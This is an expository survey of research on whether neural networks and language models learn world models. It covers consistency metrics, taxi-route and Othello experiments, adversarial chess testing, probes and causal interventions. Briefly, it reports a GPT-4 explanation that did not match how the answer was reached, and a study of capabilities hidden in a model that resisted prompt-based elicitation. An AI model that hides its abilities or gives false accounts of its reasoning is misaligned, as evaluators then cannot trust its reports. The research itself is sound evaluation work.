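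Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, found a case where models' stated reasons were not the real ones. They gave models from the GPT-4 generation descriptions of pulley systems, written in diagram-drawing code, and asked how much each system reduced the force needed to lift a weight. The models gave the exact answer 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys, which suggests that they were roughly counting pulleys without working out how the rope ran.

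The researchers then paired each working system with a jumbled one that had the same number of pulleys, and asked the models which gave the greater mechanical advantage. The models chose correctly 81% of the time on average. GPT-4 explained one of its correct choices by saying that the system had more pulleys and a longer rope. Rope length does not affect mechanical advantage, and both systems had three pulleys, so the model cannot have reached the right answer from a difference in the number of pulleys.

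The models' earlier success probably did not come from understanding the mechanism either. In a third test, the faulty system looked properly connected but transferred no force to the weight. The two models that Robertson and Wolff could still test averaged 51%, no better than guessing, so the models may have succeeded earlier by noticing that the parts were out of place. Newer models may do better, but a plausible explanation from one of them would not be enough to show that it does.

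A model's stated reason is most useful as a source of predictions. Gemini's rule about sorting shapes by size implies that it would remove the two smallest shapes wherever they were. To test this, an experimenter could put the two smallest shapes in the middle of a new grid, with larger ones at the top and bottom, and see which shapes Gemini removes when it isn't asked for a rule.

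## Consistency and transfer tests of trained sequence models

Checking how a model will handle new cases is easier when the rules of its domain are fully known, as with a board game or a street map. Researchers can train a network only on sequences of moves or directions and then compare its behaviour with the true structure. Most of these networks are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The tests mainly concern state representations and transition models.

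The obvious test, whether the network's next move is legal, is not enough to show that the network tracks the state of the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of states.

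Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has captured the rules completely if it scores perfectly, meaning that after every possible history it allows all the legal moves and no others. But a model with a nearly perfect score may not have captured the rules at all, as the Connect-4 program shows.

### Histories that lead to the same state

A better test follows from a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s about systems with finitely many states and fixed rules. Two histories lead to the same state if and only if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. If the states differ, the shortest continuation that is legal after only one history may be many moves long.

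Suppose each Connect-4 column holds only four discs. Dropping discs in columns 1, 1 and 2 produces the same board as columns 1, 2 and 1, so a model should allow the same continuations after both. Dropping all three in column 1 produces a different board. Every column still has room on both boards, so the same next moves are legal. The continuation "1, 1" is legal only on the first board, because column 1 on the second has room for just one more disc.

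Vafa and colleagues base two measures on this. To measure *compression*, they take two histories that lead to the same state and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both. To measure *distinction*, they take histories that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. Let D be the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but break the rules at their last step from q₂. Let D̂ be the set of continuations that the model treats this way. Then:

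distinction recall = the share of D that the model allows after the first history but not after the second

distinction precision = the share of D̂ that really is legal from q₁ but not from q₂

The random Connect-4 program allows every continuation after every history. Its compression is therefore perfect but its distinction recall is zero, so a test needs both measures.

A trained network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so the researchers have to decide how high the probability must be for a move to count as allowed. In their main tests, they set the cut-off at 1%.

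### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan, taken from a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north, east, east", but none included the map. One transformer learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from the shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks through the streets.

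All three networks gave legal routes between new pairs of places 96% to 99% of the time. The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. The researchers also trained a small classifier to identify the taxi's current intersection from each network's internal activity. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read correctly | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
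|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100 | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 |
| Shortest routes with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 |

All three networks seem to have learned the map by the first two measures. But when two routes led to the same place, the networks trained on shortest routes nearly always allowed different continuations after each, and the network trained on random walks did so half the time. The random-walk network scored 100% on this compression test when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, so its inconsistency appeared only in longer continuations.

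The researchers then tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. They kept the true intersections and added a false street only when a route could not be drawn without one. The map for the network trained on random walks had streets running in impossible directions and passing over other streets. As a control, they put random errors into correct routes so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The control did not quite match the network's errors, because each faulty route received one wrong direction, whereas a network may make several errors once it has taken a street that does not exist.

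In the most practical test, the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, as might happen when a road is closed. They always left a legal route to the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were legal from start to finish.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
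| Shortest routes with traffic | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

An average shortest route had about 39 directions, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would include at least one. About the same share of the first network's routes failed, which suggests that one detour was often enough to make it fail, whereas a driver with a map would take another road.

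The network trained on random walks performed well when something unexpected happened, even though its compression score was only 50% and its map looked wrong. A poor compression score is therefore not enough to predict that a network will fail in such cases.

### How strict the measures are

The compression score depends heavily on the cut-off. When Vafa and colleagues repeated the test on the network trained on random walks, it scored 16% with a cut-off of 10%, 46% with a cut-off of 1% and 79% with a cut-off of 0.01%. With a cut-off of 0.0001% it scored 99%, but distinction recall fell to 11%, because the network then counted as allowing almost anything. Vafa and colleagues conclude that every network was incoherent at every cut-off. This is true if "coherent" means perfect, but at 0.01% the network also scored at least 97% on both distinction measures, so these results are weak evidence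 that it failed to learn the map.

The cut-off creates a different problem for the networks trained on shortest routes. Their training data contained no turns that lead away from the destination, so such a network can be expected to give a legal turn of that kind almost no probability even if it has learned the map correctly. The detours are much better evidence against these networks because they do not depend on a cut-off.

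Compression is also scored all or nothing for each pair of histories. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair and counted a single disagreement as a failure. Suppose, hypothetically, that each continuation has 40 steps and that the network treats the two histories differently at one step in a thousand, independently each time. It would pass only about 30% of the pairs (0.999^1200).

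Some networks do pass. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that other researchers had trained on Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and capture their opponent's. The network trained on randomly generated legal games scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on distinction. The one trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and had a distinction recall of 27%. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a tenth of the moves with random legal ones, the first network still completed 97% of games legally, while the second completed 5%. Championship games leave out the legal moves that good players avoid, which random games include. The robot model trained only on an expert's actions had a similar weakness.

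The researchers also gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the seating completely. The compression score tested whether models treated sets of clues with the same meaning alike. A model passed on a pair of such sets only if it judged each of five further statements the same way after both. GPT-4 scored 21%, and the best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 110B, scored 53%. If its errors were random, a model that judged 84% of individual statements correctly would also score about 21%. GPT-4 was therefore inconsistent, but less than its low score implies. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier.

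### How a model learns something new

The tests so far examine a network on the task it was trained for. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network uses the true state when it learns a new task. The researchers *fine-tune* a trained network, which means training it further on a small new data set, and then examine its predictions for cases that the data set left out. Many rules fit so few examples, so the predictions show the network's *inductive bias*, its tendency to generalise in one way and not another. The researchers call this test an inductive bias probe, although it does not read the network's internal activity.

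The procedure is simplest when there are finitely many states. The researchers assign each state an output of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the network on some examples and record its predictions for other histories. They then repeat this from the original network with new random outputs. *R-IB* (respecting state) measures how often predictions agree for histories that lead to the same state, and *D-IB* (distinguishing state) measures how often they differ for histories that lead to different states.

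In the toy table below, histories A and B lead to state 1, and C leads to state 2. Each row is a separate round of fine-tuning, and each group of three digits gives a network's predictions for A, B and C.

| Outputs for states 1 and 2 | Network that uses the state | Network that splits state 1 | Network that merges the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
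| 1 and 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| R-IB (A agrees with B) | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| D-IB (A or B differs from C) | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Even the ideal network has a D-IB of one half, because two states get the same output half the time by chance. The researchers therefore rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The ideal network then scores 1 on both, the network that splits a state scores 0 on R-IB, and the network that merges states scores 0 on D-IB.

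### From orbits to gravity

The main example comes from astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also explained the ellipses and could be applied to other problems. On the scale described earlier, Kepler's model is like an orrery and Newton's is like a simulator that includes gravity.

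Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in position in new solar systems. They then fine-tuned it on 100 small data sets whose outputs were simple functions of the quantities that determine motion in Newton's theory (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). After fine-tuning, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

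They also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave a simple statistical method the true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

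The results show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law. The formulas don't establish the stronger claim by Vafa and colleagues that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A search of this kind returns a formula even when the predictions follow no law, and errors without any pattern could also produce a different formula each time.

The network's lack of information about mass doesn't explain all the failures. The comparison may seem unfair because the statistical method was given the planet's mass, while the network saw only positions. It could not have worked out the mass from these, since a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. But in the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled each planet's forces so that mass made no difference. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where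 both masses affect the motion, and the search still failed to find Newton's law.

A reply, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), attributes the failure to how the network was set up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, and according to the reply it never fully did. The reply proposes building in spatial smoothness and stability, and reports that how much past data a transformer can use controls whether it learns a Keplerian or a Newtonian model. If the reply is right, the orbit study is evidence about one way of training transformers, not about what transformers can learn in general.

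Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. Their training data certainly included Newton's law, so they failed because they did not recognise that it applied. The test was very small, with only five solar systems and one prompt.

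The orbit study comes closer to testing causal knowledge than the other tests in this section, because Newton's law also gives the orbit a planet would follow if its sun were heavier. But a network could predict the forces along an ordinary orbit without being able to predict how a heavier sun would change that orbit. A more direct test would double the sun's mass partway through a simulated orbit and compare the network's predictions with the planet's new path.

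### What a network needs for its own task

The researchers also applied the probe to two domains with finitely many states. In one, an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of two to five positions. Networks of several designs learned to make only legal moves. With two positions they also generalised well by state, but their scores fell as the line got longer. With five positions the transformer's R-IB was 0.48, while an LSTM, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78.

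The other domain was Othello. The table compares a transformer trained on 20 million games with a network of the same architecture that was fine-tuned from random weights. The last three rows give the percentage of correct answers on new tasks that depend only on the board.

| | Not trained on Othello | Trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| D-IB | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which colour has more discs | 75.4 | 95.6 |
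| Whether black has more discs in the top or bottom half | 85.5 | 96.5 |
| Whether black has more discs on the edge | 96.7 | 99.6 |

Going by the first two rows, training on Othello did not help the transformer generalise by board and may have made it worse. In the last three rows, however, the trained network did better than the untrained one on every task that required information about the board. Vafa and colleagues state that networks with better probe scores also do better on the new tasks, and they report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 without their signs. But when calculated from their tables, which cover five designs with and without training, the correlations for accuracy have the reported sizes but are negative, so networks with a higher combined R-IB and D-IB score tended to be less accurate. The largest of these correlations also depends heavily on one untrained network with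 an extreme score. The correlations are therefore no evidence that the probe predicts success on new tasks. The contrast between trained and untrained transformers suggests that a network can score poorly on the probe and still have learned much that is useful about the board.

The researchers suggest that the networks group boards by which moves are legal, because they were trained only to predict legal moves. Different Othello boards can allow the same moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of such boards and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the resulting board still had exactly the right legal moves. A representation of the legal moves is weaker than one of the full board, but it is much more than the random Connect-4 program has.

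### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Requiring a model to recover a domain's rules completely may be too strict. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, point out that no method can guarantee this from examples alone, even in quite simple domains. They test for a weaker property, *soundness*. A chess model is sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. It doesn't have to give any probability to the other legal moves, so the test needs no probability cut-off.

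Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers on between 500,000 and 16 million chess games. Some learned from random games and others from games between people or chess programs. In ordinary test games, the networks with the most training data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had an adversary play white against each network. At each turn, the adversary chose the legal move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply.

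No network was sound. A network trained on 10 million random games broke the rules in 97% of games against the adversary and in 67% of games against an opponent that moved at random. A network trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess did much better at first, but it broke the rules more often when the game began from an unfamiliar position. The table shows the percentage of games in which the Lichess network broke the rules.

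| Opponent | Opening from the training games | 20 random moves first | 40 random moves first | 60 random moves first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 11 | 24 | 36 | 50 |
| Adversary | 39 | 67 | 79 | 86 |

Some illegal moves were to be expected. In ordinary games, 99.85% of this network's moves were legal, and at that rate it would still make at least one illegal move in about 7% of games in which it moved 50 times. People who know the rules of chess occasionally make illegal moves too, so a single one is little evidence about competence. The rise from 39% to 86% is more informative, because the rules are the same in strange positions as in familiar ones, and a network that had learned them in a general form should not have become so much worse. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network had seemed sound because strong play kept it in familiar positions.

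Failures included wrongly predicting the end of the game as well as making illegal moves. Wrongly predicted endings made up about half of the adversary's successes against the network trained on 10 million random games. These are real errors about the rules, since the random games ended only when the rules required it. But 70% of the Lichess games ended early, usually because somebody resigned, so a network trained on them may only be predicting a resignation when it predicts an early end. When white played the moves that the Lichess network rated most likely, the network wrongly ended 21% of games but made an illegal move in only 3%.

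Balogh and Jelasity also found that many networks suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. The number of moves played has little to do with which moves are legal, so this suggests the networks relied partly on irrelevant features of the sequence. The researchers repeated the whole study with 24 networks of a newer design and reached the same conclusions.

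### Failed tests and missing models

All these researchers use a network's failures to infer something about what it has learned. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* (ICML 2025) argues that a failed test alone does not show that a model lacks a robust world model. To support that conclusion, it argues, researchers must also either examine the model's internals or explain why the test fully elicited what the model can do. *Elicitation* means trying to get a model to perform at its best, for example with better prompts, tools or further training.

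The objection has some support. Researchers, including Yuan and Søgaard (2025) in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have found information about the board inside Othello networks. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter et al. (2025) tested ways of bringing out abilities that they had hidden in a model. On a code-generation task, only fine-tuning worked, so a tester who relied on prompts would have wrongly concluded that the ability was absent.

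The objection is strong against the small experiment with language models and planetary forces, which used one prompt and no fine-tuning. It is weaker against the taxi detours, because the networks had been trained to give legal directions. Information about the map doesn't help a passenger if the network doesn't use it when the taxi takes an unexpected turn. Whether we say the network has a world model then depends on how much help we allow it, just as whether we say a baby represents a hidden toy may depend on whether we ask her to look or to reach.

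The inductive bias probe already includes fine-tuning, but with only 100 examples at a time. With 500 examples, the Othello transformer's D-IB improved from 0.62 to 0.85, but its R-IB worsened from 0.70 to 0.58.

Fine-tuning also carries the opposite risk, since enough of it will teach a network something it had not learned before. One check is to give an untrained network the same fine-tuning and see how much worse it does. The comparison on the Othello board tasks does this, and the trained transformer's lead of 20 percentage points on counting discs must come from what it learned by predicting moves.

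These results are harder to apply to the strongest AI systems. The taxi, orbit and chess networks had between 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and each learned from a single kind of sequence. Large language models learn from far more varied text, including maps, rulebooks and physics textbooks. A language model might therefore pass tests that these networks failed, but it might do so with the help of memorised descriptions, which the smaller networks never saw. Researchers could use the same tests on a language model by inventing a city or a game, supplying its rules only through examples, and then introducing detours that none of the examples contain.

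## Evidence from inside neural networks

The taxi networks often failed after a single detour, even though a small classifier could read the taxi's position from their internal activity more than 90% of the time. Researchers who look inside networks therefore try to find out both whether information is there and how the network uses it.

Suppose a network forecasts storms. The evidence would be weakest if researchers could only decode air pressure from the network's *activations*, the numbers its units pass on as they process an input. It would be stronger if they changed the internal value for pressure and the forecast changed as it should. It would be strongest if they found that the internal variables were related to each other in the same way as the variables in a causal model of the weather, as Fodor's standard requires.

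### A network trained on lists of moves

Researchers developed many of these methods on one small network. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves in Othello. A legal move encloses a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs then change colour. The network received each game as a list of up to 60 labels, such as E3. Nothing in the data indicated that there was a board, that E3 was next to E4 or that discs had colours.

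After training on 20 million random games, the network's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. For a second network, trained on championship games, the top-ranked move was illegal 5% of the time. To check whether the first network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network on games that left out one of the four possible opening moves. On games it had not seen, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.02% of the time.

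They then trained *probes*, small models that read a variable from a network's activations, to classify each square as black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies the activations by fixed weights and adds the results, while their nonlinear probe was a small two-layer network. The table gives each probe's percentage error rate at the layer where it did best. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time.

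| | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Nonlinear probe | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |

### Controls for probes

The 1.7% error rate would be little evidence that the network represents the board if the probe itself had computed the board from the moves. The list of moves determines the board, so any network that preserves the list also preserves information about the board in some form. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello and apply them to the list.

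The untrained network is a control for whether the probe itself calculates the board. The network's random weights scramble the moves without calculating anything useful, and the nonlinear probe got 25% of squares wrong when applied to it. Since the probe could not calculate the board accurately from scrambled moves, training must have made the network do most of that calculation.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, called a *control task*. In their language experiments, they assigned each word a random label and trained a probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so any success must come from the probe's own ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task *selectivity*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two probes both identify parts of speech with 97%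 accuracy, but one gets 92% of the random labels right and the other 70%. Their selectivity is 5 points and 27 points respectively. The second probe's result is better evidence about the network, because that probe is less able to memorise answers.

### Editing the internal board

To test whether the network used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues changed that representation. Suppose it is black's turn, C4 is black, D4 is white and E4 is empty. Black can play E4, because the new disc and the one on C4 would enclose D4. If D4 were black, this row would no longer make E4 legal. The researchers kept the list of moves the same and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified D4 as black. They could then check whether the network stopped predicting E4.

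For each edit, they counted the illegal moves among the network's top predictions and the legal moves missing from them, judging legality by the edited board. Over 1,000 edits, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they scored its predictions from before the edit against the edited board. Over another 1,000 edits, which produced boards that could never arise in legal play, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorized the right moves for these boards, because no game in its training data could have reached them.

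The researchers adjusted the activations to change the probe's output, without considering which moves the network would then predict. The edits therefore did not guarantee the match, which makes it good evidence that the network uses this information to choose moves.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Linear probes had done badly, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network does store the board linearly, but it records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than its colour. A linear probe that classified squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" or "empty".

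The difference follows from simple algebra. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then s × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can only add weighted numbers, and no weighted sum of s and t equals their product. The probe can still recognise empty squares and guess the colour of the rest. About 53% of squares are empty, so this would give an accuracy of 53% + 47%/2, or about 76%, close to what Nanda and colleagues found.

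The simpler code also made editing easier. Turning a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed set of numbers, the "mine" direction, to the activations at each layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

One of their controls was weak. A linear probe on an untrained network was right only about 35% of the time, while always guessing the most likely answer for each square would have been right 62% of the time. A properly trained probe should do at least as well as that fixed guess, so Li and colleagues' untrained network is a fairer comparison.

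A researcher may therefore fail to decode a variable only because they looked for the wrong one. Nanda and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a network that calculates gravity might store the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for the distance would call the representation nonlinear, but Newton's law uses the square.

Later studies found similar boards in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using a separate probe for each square ignores the distinction between square and colour. It reports that the directions for different squares share structure, which suggests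 that the network does not store the board as 64 unrelated records.

### A board the network may not use

Balogh and Jelasity found signs that chess-playing networks made little use of the board state that probes could read from their activations. They had an adversary choose moves that made the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. If the networks relied on that board state, this should have been effective at provoking illegal moves, but in many cases it worked less well than random play. Of the illegal moves the adversary provoked from the network trained on 16 million Lichess games, 81% were also illegal on the probe's board, so in those cases the network made an illegal move even though the probe had the relevant part of the board right.

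However, they read the board from the last layer, where the network has almost finished choosing its move. The board there could be left over from an earlier calculation that used it. The results are therefore evidence that the last layer's board has little influence, but weaker evidence about the middle layers, where edits to Othello-GPT's board were effective. To find out whether the board in the chess networks' middle layers influences the move, researchers would have to edit it there.

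### Copying a value from one run to another

Editing a variable tests whether the network uses it, but a causal model also specifies how variables depend on one another. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed *interchange interventions* to test these dependencies. Researchers run a network on two inputs, copy part of its internal activity from one run into the other, and compare the new output with the one a proposed algorithm predicts.

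Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. Researchers suspect that it first calculates a + b, stores the result in one group of units, and then adds c. They run it on 2, 3 and 4, which gives 9, and on 6, 1 and 5, which gives 12. They then repeat the first run, but replace the activity of those units with their activity from the second run. The predicted output depends on what the units represent. If they store a + b, the output should be 7 + 4 = 11.

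| What the copied activity represents | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 7 + 4 = 11 |
| b + c | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| a alone | 6 + 3 + 4 = 13 |
| The final total | 12 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

These explanations all predict the same answer to an ordinary sum, but copying the value distinguishes them because each then predicts a different number. The researchers repeat the test with many pairs of inputs and report how often the output matches an explanation's prediction, which they call *interchange intervention accuracy*. If every intervention on the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

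A network may spread a value such as a + b over many units, so researchers often need to transform the activations before copying the value. They look for a transformation that puts it into a few coordinates, copy those coordinates, and reverse the transformation. Geiger and colleagues use rotations, which are linear.

The algorithm in this example is a causal model of a calculation, with no information about causes in the world. To show that a network has a causal model of the weather, researchers would need to match the network to an algorithm with variables for pressure, needle and storm. They would then copy the needle's value from a low-pressure run into a high-pressure run and check that the forecast stays the same.

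### Dormant pathways

An edit can produce exactly the predicted output even if the network never normally uses the part that researchers edited. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described how this can happen in 2023. Take a network with input x and three hidden units, where units 1 and 3 hold x and unit 2 always holds 0. The output is

2 × unit 2 + unit 3,

which equals x. Unit 1 has no effect on the output, and unit 2 is dormant because it never changes.

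When x = 1 the units hold 1, 0 and 1, and when x = 5 they hold 5, 0 and 5. Suppose researchers copy the average of units 1 and 2 from the second run into the first, adding 2 to both units to raise their average from 0.5 to 2.5. The units now hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Normally only unit 3 carries x to the output, and the edit worked by activating unit 2, but the result is the same as if the average of units 1 and 2 carried x.

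Researchers can check for this by leaving out the part of the edit that doesn't affect later calculations, which here is unit 1. Unit 2 is 0 in both runs, so copying it alone changes nothing.

Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov's definition of an illusion would also count some reasonable explanations as illusions, and that the practical examples came from how his team trained and tested the method. The toy network still shows that a correct output is not enough to identify the pathway the network normally uses. The risk of an illusion is greatest when researchers search for the edit that best changes the output. It is smaller for Othello-GPT, because Nanda and colleagues took their directions from a probe trained only to read the board.

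### Mappings that do the work themselves

The transformation used to match a network to an algorithm can also be too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow any reversible transformation. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different internal activity and that this activity can be set to produce any output.

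This is a more serious version of the problem with powerful probes. If every input produces distinct activity in the network, a complicated transformation can identify the input from that activity, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and write back activity that produces that output. The network would pass the test even though the transformation had done the calculation.

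Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". With flexible transformations, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler transformations were enough for a perfect match, so the simplicity of a successful transformation may be more informative about a network than the match itself.

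The theorem does not apply if researchers allow only linear transformations, but they will then miss anything the network stores nonlinearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends the restriction on the grounds that nobody has found a pretrained large language model in which a nonlinear representation acts as a causal variable. However, researchers have found clearly nonlinear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The restriction is therefore an assumption, though it has worked well so far. Testing the same transformation on an untrained network is a good safeguard, because it would have exposed the perfect scores in Sutter's experiment as misleading.

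### Several explanations of one network

Even with a sensible restriction, more than one algorithm may fit. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many algorithms can match the same network, as Sutter and colleagues note. For example, one way to determine whether exactly one of two switches is on is to check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. Another is to check whether the first is on and the second is off, or the reverse. These methods have different intermediate steps, and a network with enough units could contain activity that matches both.

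This resembles the medical example, in which two causal models fitted every choice the AI system had made. Internal measurements can rule out explanations that fit the behaviour, but more than one may remain. A person relying on the network doesn't need to choose between the remaining explanations if they all predict the same behaviour in the situations of interest. Someone who wants to know whether the network represents pressure as the cause of a storm does need to choose, unless every remaining explanation includes that relation.

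### Likely, unlikely and impossible events

Language models are harder to study than Othello-GPT because nobody has a complete list of the facts they might represent. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu et al., 2025; accepted for ICLR 2026) examined how language models represent the plausibility of events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable.

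The researchers gave eleven language models pairs of sentences that differed in category and recorded the activations at the final full stop. For each pair of categories, they subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the results to get a *difference vector*:

v = average of (r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the activations for the two sentences. To classify a new pair, they measured how far each sentence's activations lay in the direction of v.

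The vectors carried over to quite different sentences. They were made using impossible events that broke laws of physics, but they also worked for biological impossibilities, such as being born with wings. Some test pairs contained the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Among models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as the probability the model gave to each sentence, and much better in some comparisons. Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality* reports that they separated improbable from impossible events with about 85% accuracy.

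Lepori and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how many people would call an event possible. The table gives some of their examples for the model Gemma-2-9B, as percentages.

| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Predicted from vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100 | 94 | 59 |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53 | 67 | 63 |
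| stay awake for 5 years | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| clean a road | 97 | 94 | 62 |
| clean a cloud | 5 | 9 | 57 |

The prediction from vectors used three numbers for each sentence, while the prediction from probability used only one. The extra numbers do not fully explain why the vectors predicted better, because three numbers from random directions did worse. *Shades of Zero* (2025), the source of the sentences used to make the vectors, reports that language models' probabilities also distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones.

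Lepori told the press that models had encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The results support the weaker claim that models contain information about which events people consider possible. A model could separate fire from snow because it associates fire with heat, without representing how heat passes into a drink. The direction separating improbable from impossible events also correlated with how easily people could imagine a sentence, whether it made sense and whether it was grammatical. Lepori and colleagues accept that this makes the direction hard to interpret, and say their evidence that it affects what models write is preliminary.

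A more demanding test would change the cause. A story could state that a spell has made fire cold and changed nothing else. It should then be possible to chill a drink with fire and impossible to boil water with it. If the internal classification changed for both, and stayed the same for sentences about snow, association alone would be a much less likely explanation.

### How Othello-GPT works out the board

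Othello-GPT is the best test of how these kinds of evidence fit together, because several groups have studied both its internals and its behaviour. Researchers can read and edit its internal representation of the board, but they have found that it computes this representation in an untidy way. Some behavioural tests suggest that it doesn't generalise based on the board state at all.

Nanda and colleagues point out that the network can't update the board one move at a time, as a person following the game would, because a game may have 60 moves and the network has only eight layers. It appears to use many local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarises one that Lin and colleagues described in 2024. One unit becomes active if somebody has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it pushes the internal values of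 B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is sometimes wrong, because whether the discs change colour depends on who owned them and what lies beyond them. Other parts of the network then have to correct it.

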